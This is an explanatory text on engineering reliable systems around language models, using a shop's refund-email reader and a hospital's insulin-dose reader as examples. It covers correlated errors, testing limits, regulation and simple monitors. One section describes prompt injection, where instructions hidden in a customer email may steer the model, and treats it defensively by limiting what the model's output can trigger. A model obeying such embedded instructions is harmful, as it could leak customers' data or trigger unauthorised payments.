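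Companies can't count on avoiding liability by blaming their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a customer because its chatbot had wrongly said that a bereavement discount could be claimed after travelling. The airline didn't say what kind of software the chatbot used, so the error may not have come from a language model. The tribunal's reasoning would apply either way, since it held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

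### Defences and what gets past them

The easiest defence is to check the model's output against other data. Under the contract, code already compares each record with the order. The shop could also have code check that the amount appears in the email, as the old parser did. This would catch invented amounts, but requests for "half the price" would go to staff because they don't state an amount. It wouldn't help when an email contains two prices and the model picks the wrong one.

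A limit on payments caps the damage from errors the checks miss. If the average refund is 35 euros, the shop pays out about 14,600 euros an hour. Suppose code stops all payments when an hour's total reaches 30,000 euros. A fault that multiplied every amount by ten would reach the limit in about 12 minutes. But if 100 refunds a day were 53 euros instead of 35, they would add only 1,800 euros to a daily total of 350,000, so the limit wouldn't stop them. It also doesn't protect customers who receive too little.

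Letting the model abstain, for example by returning null or UNCLEAR, helps with emails that are visibly ambiguous. Some teams also send the same request several times and pass it to a person if the answers differ. Repeating the request doesn't catch mistakes that the model makes every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) looked at difficult science questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude models both got wrong, and found that their shared wrong answers were highly consistent. The comparison covered only 46 questions.

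Human reviewers often miss rare errors. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading refund records is a different task, but wrong records are just as rare, and they become rarer as the automatic checks improve.

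People also tend to accept a suggested answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The shop's reviewers should therefore write down the amount from the email before they see the model's. The shop can also measure how many errors they catch by mixing in records it knows are wrong, as long as those records can't reach the payments system.

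Some calls never return. A timeout lets the program stop waiting after, say, 30 seconds, try once more, and put the email in a queue if the second call also fails. Unlimited retries would make an overloaded provider slower for everyone. Timeouts don't catch wrong answers that arrive on time.

When the model is unavailable, the program can fall back to the 600 old rules, which read about 90% of emails and send the rest to staff. But unused rules go out of date as the shop adds products and couriers, so the shop should run them on some emails every day, even when the model is working, and compare the results with the model's. The fallback also starts only when a failure is detected.

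Finally, the shop can make its actions easier to reverse. It could hold each refund for a day and email the customer the amount. Customers offered too little would probably reply, but those offered too much have little reason to. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending one customer's details to another.

### What gets past two defences

Suppose the reader produces 100 wrong records a day. An automatic check catches 80 of them, and human reviewers catch half of the remaining 20, so 10 wrong records reach the payments system.

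This assumes that reviewers are as likely to catch an error the check misses as any other. If they catch half of all errors but none of those the check misses, 20 wrong records get through and the review adds nothing. This could happen if reviewers, like the code, only compare each record with the order. Neither would notice the earlier mistake of 53 euros instead of 35, because finding it requires reading the email.

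Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share of errors that two checkers both miss:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of errors that the two checkers miss, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. For the shop, p₁ is 0.2 and p₂ is 0.5, so the formula becomes 0.1 + 0.2ρ. With no correlation, 10 of the 100 errors get through, and a correlation of 0.25 raises that to 15. The largest correlation possible with these two rates is 0.5, which lets 20 through.

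Reviewing every record would also take about 165 hours a day, which would cost more than having no model. Reading only the largest 5% of refunds would take staff about eight hours a day and cost $76,000 a year. If those refunds contained 5 of the 20 errors that got past the check, staff would catch two or three and miss the other 17 or 18, though those they caught would probably be among the most expensive.

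### Independent programs with the same faults

Engineers once hoped to avoid shared errors by having separate teams write the same program. This approach, called N-version programming, runs several versions on each input and takes the majority answer. If three versions fail independently, each on a small share p of inputs, the majority fails on only about 3p² of them.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately also fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working separately, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. Twenty-three programs succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed.

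The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that two or more programs should have failed together on about 127 inputs if their failures had been independent. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Some programmers had made the same mistake when testing whether three points lay on a line. They checked for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees.

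Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not apply to other programs and didn't conclude that the method never works. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that minor differences in the development environment probably wouldn't prevent many shared failures.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still helped, since a single program failed on 387 inputs on average and a group of three on 131. But if the failures had been independent, a group of three would have failed on fewer than one input.

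Two versions can be useful without a vote if the system can do something safe when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned its signals red if the results differed. The shop could similarly hold a refund and send the email to staff.

The shop already has a second version, its old rules. In the earlier cost example, the rules misread 18 of the 9,000 easier emails a day and the model misread 70. If the shop ran both on all 9,000 and their errors were independent, they would both misread the same email about once a week. Staff would have to spend an hour and a half a day reading the 88 or so emails on which the two disagreed. At worst, the model would make the same mistake on all 18 emails that the rules misread, but this seems unlikely because a list of patterns and a language model work so differently.

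### Language models with the same errors

Different language models tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

Adding more models to a panel therefore helps less than it should. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. With an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors, they were worth

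9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The same calculation gave 5.8 votes for human annotators. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so nine models would probably do better on ordinary refund emails. The ambiguous emails are the ones most likely to need a second opinion, though.

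A majority can also outvote the best model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote didn't always select it.

Choosing among several models' answers cannot help when all of them are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The estimate based on correlations between pairs of models was only about 2.3%. The 5.2% is uncertain because it rests on 17 problems, but it suggests that checking models two at a time can underestimate how often a whole panel fails.

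Picking a checker from another company may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open models judge whether statements were true. In one test, which read the judgements from the models' internal activity, the correlation between the two models' errors was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But 8.9% of false statements were still accepted by both models in the different-family pairs, compared with 9.8% in the same-family pairs. With another way of reading the judgements, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

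In the refund example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the errors that get through from 17 a day to 15. Raising the second checker's catch rate from 50% to 60% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would have the same effect. The shop should therefore compare checkers by testing them on its own wrong records and counting the errors each one catches that the first check missed.

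### Outages at a shared provider

Models can also become unavailable together. On December 11, 2024, a new monitoring service overloaded OpenAI's internal systems, and all of the company's services failed or became much slower for more than four hours. If the refund reader had relied on these services, about 1,800 emails would have arrived during the outage. The old rules could have processed about 1,600 of them, and staff would have needed around three hours to handle the rest.

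A contract with a second provider would have helped that day, but a backup helps less if both providers depend on the same company. The Cloudflare outage in November 2025 made both ChatGPT and Claude's website, which competing companies run, unavailable to many people. A shop that pays for a backup should ask what the two services share, such as a cloud region or a network supplier, and check that its own fallback doesn't depend on the service that has failed.

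### Instructions in an email

A language model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's email as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give the shop's instructions priority, but nothing guarantees that they will, so a model may follow an instruction in the email, which is called prompt injection. The instruction may come from someone other than the customer, for example in a forwarded message.

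The old parser didn't have this weakness, because an email could match its patterns but not change them. Other programs have long had similar weaknesses. For example, a database may run commands that an attacker types into a web form. Programmers can prevent this by keeping commands and data strictly separate, but language models have no equally reliable separation.

Filters and warnings in the prompt stop some attacks. But an attacker can keep trying, and if a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

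1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A second model that reviews the records may not help, because it reads the same email and may follow the same instruction.

The main way to limit the harm is to restrict what the model's output can trigger. Under the refund reader's contract, a record can lead only to a refund on the sender's own order. An attacker who made the model return the largest amount allowed would get a full refund on their own order. They could have got the same record by writing an ordinary email that falsely said the kettle had arrived broken. The shop already needs a defence against that kind of fraud, such as asking for a photograph or the return of the item.

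An agent that could search all customers' orders and send emails would be far more dangerous, because a successful attack could make it send one customer's details to another. If the shop wants such an agent, code should restrict each session to the orders of the customer who wrote in, and a person should approve any message to a new address. The refund reader should pass on only its four fields, because an instruction in the email could reach the next model through a free-text summary.

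## Showing that the component is safe, and showing it again after a change

When the refund reader gets an amount wrong, the shop can usually correct the payment later. Some mistakes can't be corrected, such as giving a patient a fatal dose of insulin. Suppose a hospital builds a similar reader that uses a model to extract the blood-sugar level from diabetes patients' messages and suggest an insulin dose. At 10,000 messages a day, a reader that suggested a dangerous dose once in a million messages would do so about every 100 days. If the hospital won't accept a higher rate, it has to show that the reader meets this limit, and show it again whenever the provider changes the model.

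### One failure in a million

By the rule of three, the hospital needs 3 million independent test messages without a dangerous dose to support this limit. At the shop's assumed price, the model calls would cost $6,000. But somebody also has to decide whether each dose was safe. At one minute per dose, that would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work. The hospital could compare the model's doses with those its doctors prescribed and read only the disagreements, but it would miss any mistake that the model and the doctor both made.

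As in the shop's tests, the reader's failure rate has to be far below the limit for it to pass reliably. A reader that failed on only one in ten million messages would still fail this test 26% of the time.

Even a clean result says less about the future than it seems to. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. For that observer, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

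t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The hospital can count messages instead of hours. After 3 million safe doses, the chance that the next year's 3.65 million messages will all be safe is 3 / 6.65, or about 45%.

### A billion hours

Some industries need far lower failure rates. A common limit for civil aircraft is one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this limit isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By their formula, a program has an even chance of running for a billion hours without failing only if it has already done so for a billion hours.

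Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the tests enough. Butler and Finelli took six programs from an earlier experiment and assumed that, as programmers removed bugs, each program would keep improving at the same rate. Finding the last bug that mattered would then take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Frequent faults tend to appear early, leaving the rare ones for later. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once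 in about 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that receives inputs slowly in use but that engineers can test quickly. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A hosted model can process many requests at once, so cost matters more than time. The same test would take about 417 million calls, which would cost about $833,000 at the shop's price, not including the cost of judging the answers. Butler and Finelli note that judging an answer often takes longer than producing it.

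Testing can still support more modest claims. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Testing can readily check the shop's limit of 0.2% wrong amounts, but the hospital's limit is 2,000 times lower.

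### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Suppose the hospital has somehow shown that its reader suggests a dangerous dose at most once in a million messages, and the provider then announces a replacement model that does better on every benchmark. Repeating the whole safety demonstration seems wasteful, because engineers often build trust in a machine through small improvements, testing each redesigned part and relying on the track record of the unchanged parts.

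This works less well for software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. With deterministic code, programmers can sometimes prove that two versions return the same output for every input, in which case the old evidence still applies. They can't prove this for two language models that give different answers.

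Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much the old evidence is worth when an assessor is confident, but not certain, that the new version is no worse. If the old version fails at a known rate p, and the assessor's confidence is c, the expected failure rate of the new version could be as high as

1 − c(1 − p)

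If we are 90% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, its worst-case probability of failure is still about one in ten, however good the old version was, because there is a 10% chance that it is worse, and in that case it could fail every time.

A few tests without a failure make a big difference, because a version that bad would almost certainly have failed at least one of them. The table shows their method applied to the hospital, assuming the old version's rate is one in a million.

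| Confidence that the new version is no worse | No tests | 1,000 clean tests | 10,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 per million | 40 per million | 4.9 per million |
| 99% | 10,000 per million | 4.7 per million | 1.4 per million |

These are expected rates in the worst case, not 95% limits, so they can't be compared directly with the 3 million tests above. Still, they are the best argument for carrying evidence over, because an assessor who starts with 99% confidence gets close to the old rate after 10,000 tests.

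The difficulty is justifying the 99%. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an assessor who starts with no opinion and has seen a method succeed n times out of n. The chance that it succeeds again is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If none of the provider's last five updates had made the model worse for the hospital, the hospital could be 6/7, or 86%, confident that the next one wouldn't either. It would take 98 such updates to reach 99%. Real updates are also much less consistent. Ma and colleagues found regressions even in updates that raised the overall score, and so did Xu and Wu. Those studies didn't measure dangerous failures, but they make 99% confidence in an untested update hard to defend.

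Littlewood and colleagues also warn against simply adding the new version's tests to the old version's record, even if the new version is certain to be no worse. If the old version was very bad, the new one might be better but still mediocre, and a mediocre version is more likely to pass the tests and then fail in use.

After a model change, the hospital can reuse its test messages more readily than its old test results. If it has 3 million messages with agreed safe doses, it can send them all to the new model for $6,000 and have code compare the answers with those doses. It still has to add recent messages.

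### Rules for components that change

Regulators often ask whether a new version is at least as safe as the old one. Littlewood and colleagues mention French railway law, which requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to its predecessor, and a US approval route in which a new medical device must be substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets makers of medical devices get approval for some changes in advance. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks the maker to describe the planned changes, how it will develop, test and release them, and what effects they could have. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. In one of the FDA's examples, described by Healthcare Dive, a maker retrains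 an intensive-care alarm to reduce false alarms. The maker tests the new version as the plan requires, updates the label and tells users.

In that example, the maker decides what to change and when. But if a company sold the insulin reader as a medical device, the model's provider could make a change that the company hadn't planned and couldn't describe in advance, a tension that Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) adds that the FDA's quality rules require makers to test a device again after changing its design, but a generative model's performance can drift without a design change.

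The FDA raised the problem in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA says the device maker has to evaluate the finished device, and asks how makers should detect and respond to a provider's updates. Possible methods include contracts and technical controls. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is considering requirements ranging from internal records to FDA authorisation before a change takes effect. If a maker needed authorisation before replacing a model, 60 days' notice of the model's retirement could be too short.

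Model providers could also voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about their models, including commitments to announce updates. Doing so wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use. The paper isn't guidance and changes no rules. It has drawn more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) strongly favours this, arguing that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get such devices approved, so it has an interest in cheaper approval. Lenz says the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

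Monitoring would help with common errors and sudden changes, but it is a poor substitute for evidence about rare, severe errors. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a test every night to catch a changed model, but a few thousand cases a night would be too few to tell us much about failures this rare. If the insulin reader fails once in a million messages, monitoring would take about 100 days on average to detect the first dangerous dose, and a patient might already have taken it.

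The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment didn't plan for and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. A new hosted model could qualify, and the company that put the system on the market has to work out whether it does. The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to keep their documentation up to date and share it with companies that build on those models. This duty gives the companies information, but not the right to delay an update.

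Functional-safety standards cover systems whose failure could injure people, such as the controls of an industrial plant. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but accepts that such tests can hardly show extremely low failure rates. The standard also requires developers to analyse the effects of a software change before they make it, which they can't do if a provider changes the model without telling them.

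Under all these rules, the company that builds the system must do most of the work, although the provider decides when the model changes. The company can reduce that work by giving the model less influence over safety.

### A simple monitor

Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing systems so that no complex program needs an extremely low failure rate. A small, separate monitor can prevent the dangerous outcomes, whatever the complex program does. They cite a 1991 draft of British guidance for nuclear plants, under which assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, and any further protection had to come from outside that software.

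For the insulin reader, a doctor could set a maximum dose for each patient. A few lines of deterministic code would compare the model's suggestion with that maximum, block anything larger and alert a nurse. The code has to get the maximum from the patient's record, because a model that misread a message could also supply the wrong limit. Every dose the model sends must pass through this code.

Suppose the model suggests a dose above the maximum once in 1,000 messages, and the monitor misses one such dose in 10,000. The rate at which these overdoses reach patients is

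1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million

The hospital would need 30 million messages to support that figure by testing the whole system. Testing the parts separately takes 3,000 messages for the model and 30,000 excessive doses for the monitor. Code can generate those doses and check the results in seconds.

The multiplication assumes that the monitor is no more likely to miss the doses the model actually suggests than the ones in its test. The hospital can remove this assumption by checking every possible case. If doses and maximums are whole numbers from 0 to 100, there are

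101 × 101 = 10,201

combinations, and a program can try them all. A proof would do the same for a larger range. The remaining risks include broken hardware and a wrong maximum in the patient's record.

When the provider changes the model, the monitor and the evidence for it stay the same, so the hospital has to repeat only the 3,000-message test. Even if the new model exceeded the maximum ten times as often, these overdoses would reach patients once in a million messages.

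In December 2025, the FDA cleared a device with a similar design, UpDoc, which uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol.

### Where no simple rule works

The maximum dose doesn't protect a patient who needs 4 units today and has a maximum of 20. If the model misreads the message and suggests 15, the monitor lets it through. A lower maximum would catch more of these mistakes but would also block more correct doses. The hospital still has to test how often the model suggests harmful doses below the maximum.

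A monitor also needs a safe fallback for when it blocks an output. The shop can hold a refund for a day, but a patient who gets no insulin may become seriously ill, so a nurse has to hear about a blocked dose quickly, including at night.

For some jobs, nobody can write the rule. Suppose the hospital also wants the model to spot messages that describe an emergency. Code can send every message containing "chest pain" to a nurse, but it would miss a patient who writes that it feels as if somebody is sitting on them. Sending far more messages to the emergency department isn't a safe default either. Hall Render notes that the FDA is considering both kinds of error, because unnecessary alarms cause anxiety, use up resources and gradually reduce trust.

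Suppose ten messages a day describe emergencies and the keywords catch nine. The keywords then miss one message in 10,000, which is 100 times the hospital's limit. To meet the limit, the model would have to catch 99% of the emergencies that the keywords miss, and these are likely to be the hardest to recognise. To show this by the rule of three, the hospital would need about 300 such messages, and the model would have to catch every one. Collecting them at one a day would take 300 days, and somebody would have to find them without relying on either the keywords or the model.

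The hospital could instead have nurses read every message and use the model only to decide the order. A mistake by the model would then delay an urgent message but wouldn't hide it. At a minute per message, the reading would take 167 hours of nurses' time a day. If the hospital can't spare that time and can't collect the test messages, it shouldn't rely on the model to find emergencies.
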